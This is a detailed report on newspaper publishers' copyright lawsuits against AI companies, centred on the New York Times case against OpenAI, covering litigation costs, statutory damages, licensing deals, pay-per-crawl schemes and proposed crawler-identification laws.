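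The Justice Department sided with OpenAI on fair use in its September 2026 statement. The technology industry welcomed the chance for a broad ruling. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from CCIA, a trade group for computer and communications companies, calls the OpenAI litigation the most important opportunity so far to resolve the question. The group's brief describes training as "among the most clearly transformative uses a court has been asked to evaluate".

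Stein may find either government document persuasive but does not have to follow it. Ross also pointed the Third Circuit to a Justice Department statement on AI. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The judges ruled for Thomson Reuters.

### Britain and Germany

In November 2025, two European courts gave opposite rulings within a week on whether a model contains copies of its training data. The High Court in London rejected Getty Images' claim that the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because the model did not store them. Getty had dropped its main claim, about training, because it could not show that the training took place in Britain.

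A regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts, and the court held that the model's parameters therefore contained copies, even though no one could read the lyrics there. European law lets companies copy works to analyse them unless the owner opts out, but the court said this exception did not cover memorisation.

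The rulings differ partly because the Munich judges had seen the model reproduce the lyrics. Neither country has a general fair use defence like America's, so the rulings are of limited help to Stein. They do bear on the Times's claim that GPT models contain its articles, but the Munich reasoning would support that claim only for passages the model can reproduce, which are a small share of the archive.

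### How much of the law is settled

An AI company that copies a whole article needs permission or a legal defence such as fair use, which the company must prove. Copyright does not protect facts, so anyone may use them. Judges decide fair use case by case, so a ruling on legal headnotes or novels does not automatically apply to newspapers.

No appeals court has decided whether training a generative model on journalism is fair use, whether market dilution counts as harm, or whether a chatbot may fetch an article to answer a question. Sulzberger was therefore wrong to call the copying theft, though he could accurately have said that AI companies were copying on an enormous scale and relying on a defence that might fail. OpenAI is just as wrong to treat two trial court rulings as confirmation that the defence succeeds.

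Under the existing decisions, the publishers' claims are strongest when a chatbot repeats an article's wording, fairly strong when it fetches an article and closely paraphrases it, and weakest when articles are used for training. If Stein draws the same line as Wikimedia, the Times could win protection for its current reporting but get nothing for most of the six million archive articles in its suit.

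## What the litigation costs and who can afford it

A newspaper that wants a court to settle these questions must first pay for years of legal work. Sulzberger put the Times's bill at more than $20 million, but the company's accounts show that it had spent over $28 million by the end of March 2026, two months before he spoke, and nearly $37 million by the end of September.

### What the Times has spent

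The New York Times Company, the newspaper's publicly traded owner, has reported "Generative AI Litigation Costs" in its quarterly results since early 2024. It treats them as a special item, meaning a cost that it leaves out of its adjusted profit. Management explained in the company's *Form 8-K* (2025) for the second quarter of that year that it does this because the costs arise from "a discrete, complex and unusual proceeding".

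| Quarter | Cost ($ million) | Running total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Q2 2024 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Q3 2024 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| Q4 2024 | 3.2 | 10.8 |
| Q1 2025 | 4.4 | 15.2 |
| Q2 2025 | 3.5 | 18.7 |
| Q3 2025 | 2.4 | 21.1 |
| Q4 2025 | 3.0 | 24.1 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.2 | 28.3 |
| Q2 2026 | 4.6 | 32.9 |
| Q3 2026 | 3.8 | 36.7 |

The figures up to March 2026 are the company's own. The last two come from trade press reports on its results, by PPC Land (2026) and by 久遠 (2026), in *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に 営業利益16.4%増*.

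Sulzberger's figure and the accounts may differ because they cover different lawsuits. The New York Times Company's *Form 8-K* (2025) for the third quarter counted only the suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which had cost $21.1 million by then. The New York Times Company's *Form 8-K* (2026), which covers the quarter in which the Times sued Perplexity, refers instead to "certain lawsuits". The company does not divide the total between the suits, but the Perplexity suit can account for no more than the $7.2 million spent in the six months before April 2026. It probably accounts for much less, because quarterly costs averaged $3.6 million in those six months, hardly more than the $3.4 million average for the first nine months of 2025.

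Sulzberger's figure of "more than $20 million" also seems to have covered Perplexity. The Media Leader quotes it directly after naming all three defendants, and Press Gazette understood it the same way. By the day of the speech the total was probably around $31 million, so his figure was true but most likely old or deliberately cautious.

The series in the accounts starts in 2024, so it excludes whatever the Times spent on preparing its complaint in 2023. The suit against Brave came too late to have added much to the total. Legal costs reduce taxable profit, so the $4.2 million that the Times spent in the first quarter of 2026 cost it $3.1 million after tax, according to The New York Times Company (2026).

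### How much that is for the Times and for a local newspaper

The Times can easily afford the litigation. In the second quarter of 2026 it spent $4.6 million on the AI suits, or 0.6 per cent of its $762.5 million revenue and 3.9 per cent of its $118.0 million operating profit. The share was slightly lower in the third quarter, when revenue was $768.5 million, according to *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines* (Katz, 2026). At the end of June the company had $1.22 billion in cash and marketable securities and no debt. In 2025 it earned about $38 million in interest and similar income, a little more than the AI suits had cost in nearly three years.

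A local newspaper might have an annual budget of $2 million, enough for perhaps ten reporters as well as editors, sales staff, printing and an office. The Times's legal costs for the second quarter alone equal more than two years of that budget, and its total legal costs since 2024 equal eighteen years of it.

A small newspaper would not need to spend as much as the Times, but its costs would not fall in proportion to the size of its archive. To prove that OpenAI had trained on 5,000 of its articles, it would still need experts to search the training data. It would also have to answer the same fair use defence, and it might face the same arguments over chat logs. Because the possible award depends heavily on the number of articles and most of these costs hardly do, a publisher with a large archive has a much stronger financial reason to sue than one with a small archive.

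### What the defendants have spent

OpenAI and Microsoft seem not to have published what they have spent on the case. The only available estimate, in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *NYT spent $20 million for its 1 lawsuit v. OpenAI*, is that OpenAI may have spent $175 million to $200 million on 22 American copyright suits and perhaps another $50 million on eight abroad. The blog calls these figures "guesstimates" and bases them on the number of suits, lawyers and firms involved.

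If the American estimate is roughly right, OpenAI has spent an average of $8 million to $9 million per suit. The average doesn't show what the Times's case cost, because OpenAI can use much of the same work against all the plaintiffs in Judge Stein's court. A publisher suing alone has nobody to share its costs with.

### What the Times might win

The Times named no sum when it sued, but it alleged billions of dollars in statutory and actual damages, according to Fortune (2023). Actual damages compensate for a proven loss, such as an unpaid licence fee. Copyright owners can claim statutory damages without proving any loss. The law normally sets these at $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, regardless of how many times a company copied the work.

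The result therefore depends on what counts as one work. The publishers want Stein to count each article. But the Copyright Act provides that all the parts of a compilation make up one work, and a newspaper issue is a compilation of articles. The Times's claim covers 6,030,928 articles published from 1928 to 2024. If the paper had published an issue every day of those 97 years, there would be 35,430 issues, though strikes sometimes stopped the presses.

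| Unit | Number | At $750 | At $30,000 | At $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 6,030,928 | $4.5 billion | $181 billion | $905 billion |
| Daily issue | 35,430 | $26.6 million | $1.06 billion | $5.3 billion |

The minimum award to the Times would be about 170 times as large if the court counted articles rather than issues. If it counted issues, the minimum would be about $10 million less than the Times had spent by September. A jury would have to award roughly $1,036 per issue to cover that spending.

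A court is unlikely to award $905 billion, but the $4.5 billion figure matters because it is based on the legal minimum of $750 per infringement. A jury that found six million separate infringements could not award less, except in special cases, such as when the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing. That gives OpenAI and Microsoft a strong reason to settle if Stein decides to count each article separately.

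The table assumes that the companies infringed copyright in every article, that the Times owns them all, that one award covers both defendants, and that none of the copyrights had expired. The articles probably start in 1928 because work from that year was the oldest that could still be under copyright when the Times sued, but anything published before 1964 lost its protection after 28 years unless the owner renewed it.

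The minimum damages also depend on whether the Times registered its articles in time. An owner can generally claim statutory damages only for a work registered with the US Copyright Office before the infringement began, or within three months of publication. The minimum would fall by $750 million for every million Times articles that OpenAI got excluded over ownership or registration.

The Second Circuit's decisions on how to count works for statutory damages help both sides. In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), the court treated each music album as one work because the owners had issued it as an album. In *EMI Christian Music Group v. MP3tunes* (2016), it allowed a separate award for each song that the record companies had also sold individually. An article that the Times published on its own web page resembles the individually sold song. A 1935 article first published in a printed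 issue is more like an album track, although the Times can reply that its online archive offered old articles individually long before OpenAI existed.

The Times can also draw on a case it lost, *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001). Freelance writers objected that the paper had supplied their articles to electronic databases without their permission. The Supreme Court ruled for the writers because the databases presented each article by itself, outside the issue in which it had appeared. That case concerned a different part of the Copyright Act, but the publishers can make a similar point about training data, which contain separate articles rather than whole issues.

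Stein could also count individually only the articles from 1981 or later, which are about a third of the Times's total. The minimum would still be about $1.5 billion. Chat GPT Is Eating the World suggests that the Times could win perhaps 7,500 times what it has spent, or $150 billion. The blog also says that all the articles in one edition count as a single work, and on that basis the Times could win at most $5.3 billion for its daily issues.

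### How a poorer publisher can sue

A publisher that cannot pay its lawyers by the hour may find some who will work for a contingency fee, a share of whatever the client wins, often about a third. The lawyers get no fee if they lose, so they take only cases where the likely award is large enough. The dispute over whether to count articles or issues could therefore matter even more to small newspapers than to the Times.

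A weekly that has published 20 articles an issue for 20 years has 20,800 articles in 1,040 issues. If it registered them all in time, the minimum award at $750 per article would be $15.6 million, and the lawyers' third, $5.2 million, might persuade a firm to take the risk. At $750 per issue, the minimum would be $780,000 and the lawyers' share $260,000, and few firms would litigate against OpenAI for years for that sum.

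Many small publishers cannot claim statutory damages because they never registered their online articles. Since July 2024 the Copyright Office has let news websites register a month of updates in one application for $95, which almost any publisher can afford. But a late registration does not bring statutory damages for copying that had already begun. A publisher without registrations can instead sue over missing copyright notices, as The Intercept did. That claim carries damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, but it is hard to prove.

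Publishers can also sue together, as the papers in the Daily News group did. Sharing experts and lawyers saves a lot of money, though each publisher still has to prove that it owns its articles and that the AI companies copied them.

In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Authors won a $1.5 billion settlement this way in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, and most of them did not have to hire a lawyer. The court awarded their lawyers $101 million in fees, less than 7 per cent of the settlement, and $2.6 million for expenses, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World. The court also set aside $18.2 million for expected future expenses.

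Newspapers may find this success hard to repeat. Anthropic settled after losing the fair use argument over its pirated library, and the lawyers could compile a usable list of books from the files it had downloaded. The settlement covered only books registered in time, which were a small part of that library. A class of newspapers would have to identify millions of articles, some owned by freelancers or news agencies, and a judge might decide there were too many individual disputes to handle in one case.

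A publisher that wins may still have to pay its own legal bill. In American courts each side normally pays its own lawyers. The Copyright Act lets a judge order the loser to pay the winner's reasonable fees, but a copyright owner can recover fees only if it registered the work in time. In *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons* (2016), the Supreme Court told judges to give substantial weight to whether the loser's position was reasonable. Two federal judges have accepted fair use for AI training, so OpenAI could lose on that question and still not have to pay the Times's fees. A small publisher that lost a weak case could also have to pay part of OpenAI's costs, which might bankrupt it.

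Congress created the Copyright Claims Board as a cheaper forum for small copyright claims, and it can award up to $30,000 in a case. It is of little use here because a defendant can decline to take part.

The cheapest option is to wait for the Times to win and then sue or ask for payment, since a fair use ruling in its favor would also help newspapers that paid nothing towards the case. Waiting is risky because a copyright owner has only three years to sue. In the Second Circuit, the period begins when the owner discovers, or should have discovered, the copying. A publisher that first learned about OpenAI's training from news of the Times's suit in December 2023 may have only until late December 2026 to sue over that copying, and Stein may not have ruled by then. Training a newer model on the same articles would start a new three-year period, but only for the new copying.

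## Licensing deals and other ways AI companies pay for news

A publisher that cannot wait for the courts can try to sell its work instead. Sulzberger advised publishers to "deal carefully", warning that AI companies "have already taken your content and intend to use it regardless". A company already using articles for free will pay only if it fears a lawsuit or wants something it cannot easily copy, such as a fast and reliable feed of new stories.

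The Audiencers advises publishers to find out whether they are getting a "product partnership" or just a "defensive payout". The difference matters most when the contract ends. A company that pays because fresh news improves its product has a reason to renew, but one that pays to avoid a lawsuit may stop once a court rules for fair use or the publisher's time to sue runs out. Publishers should also check whether the contract waives their claims over past copying.

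### What a publisher can sell

The right to train on articles is the hardest to take back because developers have no reliable way to remove one newspaper's influence from a finished model. That influence remains after the contract ends, but the contract can bar the company from training later models on the same articles.

Publishers have more bargaining power when they license news for retrieval. A chatbot needs current news, and the publisher can stop supplying it when the contract expires. That threat is weak unless the publisher's reporting is distinctive, because a chatbot can often get the same facts from a competitor or a search index.

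A licence to display excerpts determines how much of an article users can read without leaving the chatbot. Longer excerpts give users less reason to click through to the article, so limits on length and rules about links can matter as much as the fee. An archive is valuable mainly because it is large, and once a company has copied all of it, only the contract limits how the company uses it.

Publishers can sell these rights separately. Le Monde's 2025 deal with Perplexity covers answers that link to its articles but excludes training, according to Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026). Rob Kelly, a former content-licensing executive who keeps a list of 99 AI deals, says the vast majority of those announced in 2024 included training. He says training is now the main focus of 40 to 50 per cent, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the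 future of publishing* (2026). This trend helps publishers that produce a lot of new reporting but does less for those whose main asset is their archive.

The form of payment also affects how much control a publisher keeps.

| Payment | Example | Effect on the publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | People Inc and Meta | Income is predictable but does not grow with use, and the publisher may never learn how much the company uses |
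| Payment per use | Reach and Amazon | Income grows with use, and the records help to price the next deal, but the buyer can switch to cheaper sources |
| Revenue share | ProRata and over 500 publications | The publisher gains if the product succeeds and gets almost nothing if it fails |
| Software and credits | Part of News Corp's deal with OpenAI | They save money only on software the publisher would have bought, and may make it dependent on the supplier |

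### The Times's deal with Amazon

On 29 May 2025 the Times announced a multi-year agreement that lets Amazon use articles from the newspaper, its cooking app and its sports site, The Athletic. Amazon can show summaries and short excerpts in products such as the voice assistant Alexa, according to Reuters' *New York Times partners with Amazon for first AI licensing deal* (2025). Amazon can also train its own models on the material.

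Neither company disclosed the price. The Wall Street Journal later reported, in an article republished by To Vima, that Amazon pays the Times $20 million to $25 million a year, all in cash. That is nearly 1 per cent of the Times's 2024 revenue. The annual payment is also about 1 per cent of the more than $2 billion that Sulzberger said the paper spent on its journalism in 2025, and it comes to $40 to $50 for each of the nearly half a million works the paper published. Two years of payments would cover everything the Times had spent on its AI lawsuits by September 2026.

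A copyright owner can license its work to one company and refuse another. Like the Times, other publishers license to some AI companies and sue others. Two News Corp subsidiaries are suing Perplexity, and Condé Nast is suing Cohere while it licenses its magazines to other AI companies. The Amazon deal helps the Times show that a licensing market exists, which is relevant to fair use. But if a jury had to estimate the Times's actual losses, OpenAI could cite the deal to argue that a broad licence costs $25 million a year, far less than the billions the Times could claim in statutory damages.

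The deal meets two of the three conditions that Kopit Levien set out in September 2026, because Amazon has permission and pays a price the Times accepted. The third, control, is harder to judge because the public terms list what Amazon may do but include little about limits. The Times also sold Amazon the right to use its work for training, which is the hardest right to take back.

The Times had also sold content to Google before, in a $100 million deal reported in 2023 that comes first on Kelly's list. That was a broader commercial agreement, so the Times can fairly call its Amazon deal its first AI licence. Kelly thinks the Times learned from the Google deal what its work was worth, and was quicker to sue OpenAI as a result.

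### How other deals compare

News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal and The Times of London, has the largest known deals in the news business. In May 2024 it allowed OpenAI to display its journalism in answers and to use it "to enhance its products", according to OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024). The deal covers current and archived articles and could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's software. In March 2026 News Corp added a deal with Meta that covers archive material and new articles from its American and British titles and is worth up to $50 million a year for at least three years.

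Together these could bring in $100 million a year, or $25 million a quarter, which would be about 1 per cent of News Corp's $2.28 billion revenue in the quarter to September 2026. The fees matter more to profit, because News Corp has already paid for the reporting. Before tax, a quarter's fees equal about 12 per cent of that quarter's $215 million net income. Kelly calls such income "gravy", which is right as long as the AI products do not take away readers who would have brought in more.

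Reach, the British owner of the Mirror and the Express, made a different kind of deal in March 2026, under which Amazon pays it according to how much of its content Amazon's Nova model and Alexa use. Reach's chief executive, Piers North, told staff that this gave Reach more control and more visibility than "one flat fee for universal access". A publisher with less bargaining power than the Times may benefit from getting records of how its content is used, even if the first payments are small.

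Most deals are much smaller than News Corp's. In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering publishers between $1 million and $5 million a year. Axel Springer, the German owner of Politico, agreed to a three-year deal worth at least $25 million to $30 million. The British magazine company Future said its OpenAI deal was "not financially material". Axios got OpenAI's software and money to open four local newsrooms.

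### Who was paying by December 2026

| AI company | News publishers it pays | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | News Corp, Axel Springer, The Guardian, The Washington Post and others | Mostly multi-year deals, some including software |
| Microsoft | People Inc, USA Today Co, the Associated Press (AP) and others | Payment per use through its marketplace |
| Google | AP, The Guardian, Der Spiegel and others | A news feed, partnerships and a pilot that pays for AI answers |
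| Meta | Reuters, CNN, Fox News, Le Monde, News Corp, Condé Nast and others | Multi-year deals, at least one with a flat fee |
| Anthropic | AP | Election polling data; price undisclosed |

Condé Nast is the latest publisher to make a licensing deal with Meta. Its former chief executive told staff about the multi-year deal before he left in early November, according to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026). Meta has a continuing reason to pay for news because it is taking its personal assistant, Muse, into new countries, where people ask it about local news, sport and politics.

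A lawsuit can also end in a licence. The Brazilian newspaper Folha sued OpenAI in August 2025 and demanded the destruction of models that used its work. By June 2026 it had settled in return for a commercial deal. Kelly expects OpenAI to settle with the Times before OpenAI goes public, perhaps by letting ChatGPT users buy Times subscriptions, games and recipes inside an answer, though there is no sign of this in OpenAI's court filings.

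In June, Sulzberger said that even Anthropic had been "unwilling to pay for the high-quality journalism it uses". This seems to have been true at the time. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that, as late as August, media executives said Anthropic believed fair use covered its use of their work and had no plans for licensing deals. In October, Anthropic was asking Australia for a rule under which publishers would have to opt out. *ABC and SBS want AI firms to pay for news* (Stan, 2026) reports that the public broadcaster SBS objected that bots routinely ignore opt-out requests.

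Just before the American midterm elections on 3 November, Anthropic signed a deal with AP. Under the deal, Claude answered questions about the latest polling data on election night and credited the agency. Adweek, which broke the story, did not say whether the deal included election results, articles or the archive. If polling data counts as journalism, Sulzberger's sentence is out of date. But one narrow deal is weak evidence that Anthropic has changed its policy, and AP was an unusually easy partner because it makes most of its money from licensing and had already signed deals with OpenAI and Google.

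### Checking the "half of 1 per cent"

Sulzberger estimates that less than half of 1 per cent of the nearly $350 billion invested privately in American AI in 2025, or less than $1.75 billion, went to the people and companies that create AI's data.

Three news deals have published prices for 2025: News Corp's with OpenAI ($50 million a year), the Times's with Amazon ($20 million to $25 million) and Axel Springer's with OpenAI ($8 million to $10 million). A full year of all three comes to at most $85 million, or 0.02 per cent of the investment.

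Many prices are secret, so a generous estimate is a better test of Sulzberger's claim. If all 99 deals on Kelly's list had been in force in 2025, those three deals and News Corp's with Meta would account for $135 million. If each of the other 95 paid $5 million, the top of OpenAI's reported range, the total would be $610 million, or 0.17 per cent. A few companies outside the news business, such as Reddit, earn far more than $5 million from a deal, but together they would have to earn over $1 billion more than this estimate assumes to prove Sulzberger wrong.

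Including Anthropic's settlement with book authors changes the result. The $1.5 billion settlement alone is 0.43 per cent of $350 billion, and adding the generous guess brings the total to 0.60 per cent. But Anthropic agreed to pay in instalments, most of them after 2025, and a settlement over piracy is not a licence. Sulzberger based his estimate on licensing deals, and it holds easily for those.

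His comparison is less useful as a measure of fairness. Private investment normally means money that investors put into companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft can pay publishers out of their own revenue. Investment also does not measure how much news contributes to the products. AI companies do pay for data they cannot get free, and "creating the data" could include the contractors they hire to write and grade training examples. One supplier of such work, Surge AI, reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024.

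### Paying by the page or by the answer

A company with thousands of potential suppliers cannot negotiate with each of them, so several firms have tried to automate the sale. Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl works at the moment a bot asks for a page:

1. The publisher sets a price and decides which bots must pay it.
2. When one of those bots requests a page, Cloudflare withholds it and replies with the web's standard code for "payment required", together with the price.
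3. The bot repeats the request with an agreement to pay, or leaves.
4. Cloudflare charges the bot's owner and passes the money to the publisher.

This scheme depends on Cloudflare's existing blocking methods, since an AI company has no reason to pay if its bot can get the page another way. It also charges once for each copy, even if the company stores the page and uses it in ten thousand answers. Microsoft's marketplace addresses that problem by paying publishers when its Copilot assistant uses their work. AP joined the marketplace after People Inc and USA Today Co, according to Digiday's *Media Briefing*. Cloudflare also has a Pay Per Use scheme, which *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models* (Southern, 2026) compares with its rivals.

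*Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) describes a guide from Prebid, an industry group that maintains advertising software. Payments in the guide range from $0.001 a page to direct deals worth $50 million a year. The imaginary regional newspaper that lost about $82,000 a year to AI Overviews had a million visits a month. At TollBit's rate of one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits, it would get about 387,000 bot visits a year. If each bot visit earned $0.001 for one page, the newspaper would make $387 a year. To make up its loss, it would have to charge about 21 cents a page and lose no AI customers.

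Google's scheme pays publishers according to the value it assigns to their contribution to AI answers. Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that Google had been quietly expanding it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* that about 100 publishers were taking part by late September. One early entrant was getting more than $1 million a year, but small and medium-sized sites received the equivalent of less than 0.1 per cent of their advertising revenue. For the imaginary newspaper, with $480,000 from advertising, that would be less than $480 a year.

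Machine-readable licence terms are meant to spare publishers and AI companies from negotiating. A publisher adds a line to its robots.txt file that points to a second file, written in the RSL (Really Simple Licensing) standard. The second file specifies which uses the publisher allows and whether it wants credit, a fee for each crawl or a fee for each answer. A bot can ignore these terms as easily as it can ignore robots.txt, but a company that ignored a posted price would find it harder to argue that the publisher had silently agreed to free copying.

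The organisation behind RSL, now called the Internet Licensing Collective, also sells a single licence covering all its members' work. *Yahoo Scout wird erster Kunde des Lizenzkollektivs ILC* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that more than 3,000 media brands are taking part. In November 2026 Yahoo became the first customer, for its AI search engine, Scout. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) explains that Yahoo pays a fee linked to revenue, which the collective divides according to how Scout uses each publisher's work. The fee is secret, but even $10 million a year would average only about $3,300 per brand.

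On the day of the Yahoo announcement, the consultancy Mather Economics estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15 to 35 per cent of AI companies' revenue. The estimate comes from an economic model, and the payments reported so far are far below that range. ProRata, a start-up that promises publishers half the revenue from answers that use their work, had signed more than 500 publications by June 2025. As far as Kelly knew in September 2026, ProRata had not yet paid them.

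The clearest sign of substantial income comes from People Inc, a large publisher that owns People magazine and has direct deals. It reported $52.7 million in "licensing and other" revenue for the third quarter of 2026 and named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors. Davies does not give Meta's share, and Apple News is a news app rather than an AI product.

### What Anthropic's settlement says about price

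Anthropic's $1.5 billion payment to authors is the biggest copyright settlement on record, according to Euronews' *Anthropic to pay €1.3bn in biggest copyright settlement on record* (2026). The payment works out to about $3,000 a book, which seems like a price newspapers could use in negotiations. At that rate, the six million Times articles in the OpenAI suit would come to $18 billion.

But articles are much shorter than books. If a typical book has 100,000 words and a typical article has 1,000, $3,000 per book is equivalent to $30 per article, or about $180 million for those six million articles. That equals seven to nine years of Amazon's payments.

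Even this lower figure is not a market price for training, because the settlement concerned only the books Anthropic had taken from pirate sites. Under Judge Alsup's fair use ruling, the company owed authors nothing beyond the purchase price for printed books it had bought, scanned and used for training, but it still faced a trial over the pirated copies. The $3,000 reflects that risk and is four times the usual legal minimum. The settlement covers past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence to train on the books in future.

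Anthropic paid $1.5 billion when it faced a trial over damages, while it was paying news publishers nothing. A newspaper's bargaining position therefore depends heavily on whether it can show that a company obtained its articles unlawfully. Copies from Common Crawl are harder to challenge than files from a pirate library.

### Small publishers and journalists

Sulzberger said that many smaller news organisations had received no offer of payment, and that the vast majority of publishers expected no significant income from AI companies. The deals since June support his account. Rijo notes that direct deals go mostly to the largest groups. Kelly thinks medium-sized publishers may be worst placed, since big ones have lawyers and small ones mostly want people to discover them.

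A small newspaper can join the Internet Licensing Collective without hiring a negotiator, but payment by use will still favour publishers with large amounts of widely read material. A weekly may be the only source of news about its town council, but few people will ask a chatbot about the council. Unless a scheme pays extra for original reporting, it will pay the weekly only for the few answers that use its work, regardless of what the reporting cost.

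In the United States, journalists have no automatic right to a share of licensing revenue. When a staff reporter writes an article as part of the job, the employer owns the copyright and can license the article without asking the reporter. Reporters get a share only if they or their union negotiate one.

Freelancers are in a better position because they keep the copyright unless they sign their rights away. The newspaper may publish the article only in the issue it was written for or a revision of that issue. The Times lost *Tasini*, the 2001 Supreme Court case over electronic databases, because of that limit. The same limit probably also prevents a publisher from licensing a freelancer's work for AI training without a contract that covers it.

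Many of the writers gained little from their victory. The Times said it would remove about 115,000 freelance articles from databases unless the writers gave up their claims to payment, and publishers increasingly required freelancers to hand over electronic rights. A freelancer who has signed such a contract may have no rights left to sell to an AI company, so *Tasini* mainly helps those whose contracts are old, vague or missing.

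Some publishers share the money with their journalists. European Union law entitles journalists to an appropriate share of what online services pay to use press publications, and Le Monde has agreed to pass on a quarter of its income from AI deals. If the Times did the same with Amazon's payments, it would pass on $5 million to $6.25 million a year, or roughly $2,500 to $3,100 each in a newsroom of 2,000. Some book authors have been offered better terms. In 2024 HarperCollins, which News Corp owns, offered some of its authors half the total fee for a three-year AI training licence, or $2,500 a title, and let each of them refuse.

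## The laws and alliances Sulzberger calls for

AI companies can offer most publishers little or nothing because they can usually do without any single publisher. To change that, Sulzberger advised publishers to push legislators and join together. He wanted the industry to agree on "a short list of clear, compelling asks" and suggested four. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of them. The European Union had gone furthest, with rules that partly met three.

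### Keeping copyright protection strong

Countries that have tried to settle the copyright question differ mainly in who has to act. Some require the developer to get permission, which the publisher can refuse. Under an opt-out rule, the developer may copy until the publisher objects, so a weekly newspaper whose staff don't know about the rule has in effect agreed. Under a compulsory licence, the developer may copy even if the publisher objects, but has to pay.

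The United States has left the matter to judges. According to *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026), the White House said in a March 2026 policy framework that it believes training on copyrighted material is lawful, but that the courts should decide and Congress should do nothing to influence them. That position rules out both a law against unlicensed training and the legal immunity that Sulzberger accused OpenAI of seeking. But the administration took a side in court when the Justice Department said in its September brief that the country had a strong interest in "rejecting any argument" that such training breaks copyright law.

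Some members of Congress want the opposite. Giella lists three proposals that would make developers liable for training on some or all copyrighted material: the COPIED Act, the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, and a discussion draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. If a bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

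The European Union's 2019 Copyright Directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works to analyse them by computer unless the owner opts out, which for online material must be done in a machine-readable form. A newspaper can opt out only on pages it controls, but other websites repeat much of its reporting. According to The Media Leader, the European Commission told the Marseille Congress that it was examining whether rights holders needed more help to license their work to AI companies.

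Britain nearly followed. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation and named an opt-out as its preferred choice. It received about 11,500 responses, and only 3 per cent of the people who used the online survey supported that choice. Respondents chose to take part and many worked in the creative industries, so the survey doesn't measure public opinion, but ministers could see from it how much resistance to expect. In March 2026 the government dropped its preference and left the law as it was. British law allows this kind of copying without permission only for non-commercial research. That restriction is little use to a publisher who cannot show that the training took place in Britain, which is why Getty had to drop its main claim against Stable Diffusion's maker.

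In India, by contrast, a government committee proposed a compulsory licence in December 2025 that would let developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed. They would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would pass the money on to copyright owners. It seems to have still been a proposal a year later.

The strongest objection to requiring permission is that it favours the companies Sulzberger is fighting. A start-up cannot pay the Times over $20 million a year as Amazon can, and the big developers have already trained on the open web. India's proposal deals with this better than the others because a company with no revenue would owe nothing. But publishers would lose the right to refuse, and Sulzberger had told them to keep a "meaningful say" over how AI companies use their work. The Indian scheme should therefore appeal only to people who think the main problem is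 money rather than consent.

A government that rejects an exception may have to defend that decision again. Australia ruled one out in October 2025, but a year later opposition to a new AI copyright proposal was growing there, according to Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*.

### Making bots identify themselves

Sulzberger wants crawlers to identify themselves, and he wants the law to "constrain their ability to strip websites without permission". American legislators have concentrated on identification.

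Three members of the House introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) on 23 July. The bill defines a stealth bot as one that visits a website without first disclosing who it is and what it will do with the page. It is not enough for the bot to give a name. It must say whether it is collecting text for training, for a search index or for retrieval, in a form the website's operator can read. The bill then forbids two things:

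1. Using a stealth bot in a way that is reasonably likely to damage or burden a website's technical or commercial operation.
2. Deliberately disguising a bot as a human visitor for use with generative AI.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could seek up to $53,000 for each violation. State attorneys general could also sue. The bill gives newspapers no right to sue, so a publisher that caught a disguised bot would have to persuade the FTC or a state attorney general to act.

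The bill does not say how to count violations. If a court counted each of the 175,000 attempts that the Times attributes to Perplexity's crawlers in August 2025 as a separate violation, the maximum penalty for that month would be about $9.3 billion. A judge is unlikely to impose a penalty that large, but even a small fraction of it would make disguising crawlers expensive.

The bill does not require bots to obey robots.txt. A crawler that disclosed it was collecting articles for training could keep collecting them until the newspaper's server blocked it. The bill would complement such blocks by helping publishers recognise which crawlers to refuse. It would do little about Googlebot, because Google could disclose that the bot collects pages for both search and AI and leave publishers with the same choice as before.

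The EU comes closer to Sulzberger's second demand. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the Commission's voluntary code also promise to follow robots.txt. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, but Meta refused.

New York's legislature passed a narrower bill in June. It covers crawlers that visit news sites and carries fines of up to $15,000 a day, according to PPC Land's *New York passes bill forcing AI crawlers to identify themselves to news* (2026). A company would pay at most about $5.5 million for a full year of violations. The law firm Clark Hill's *New York Ends Legislative Session Focused on Surveillance Pricing and Website Crawlers* (2026) predicted that Governor Kathy Hochul would not act on the bill until after the November election. By early December, she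 had apparently neither signed nor vetoed it.

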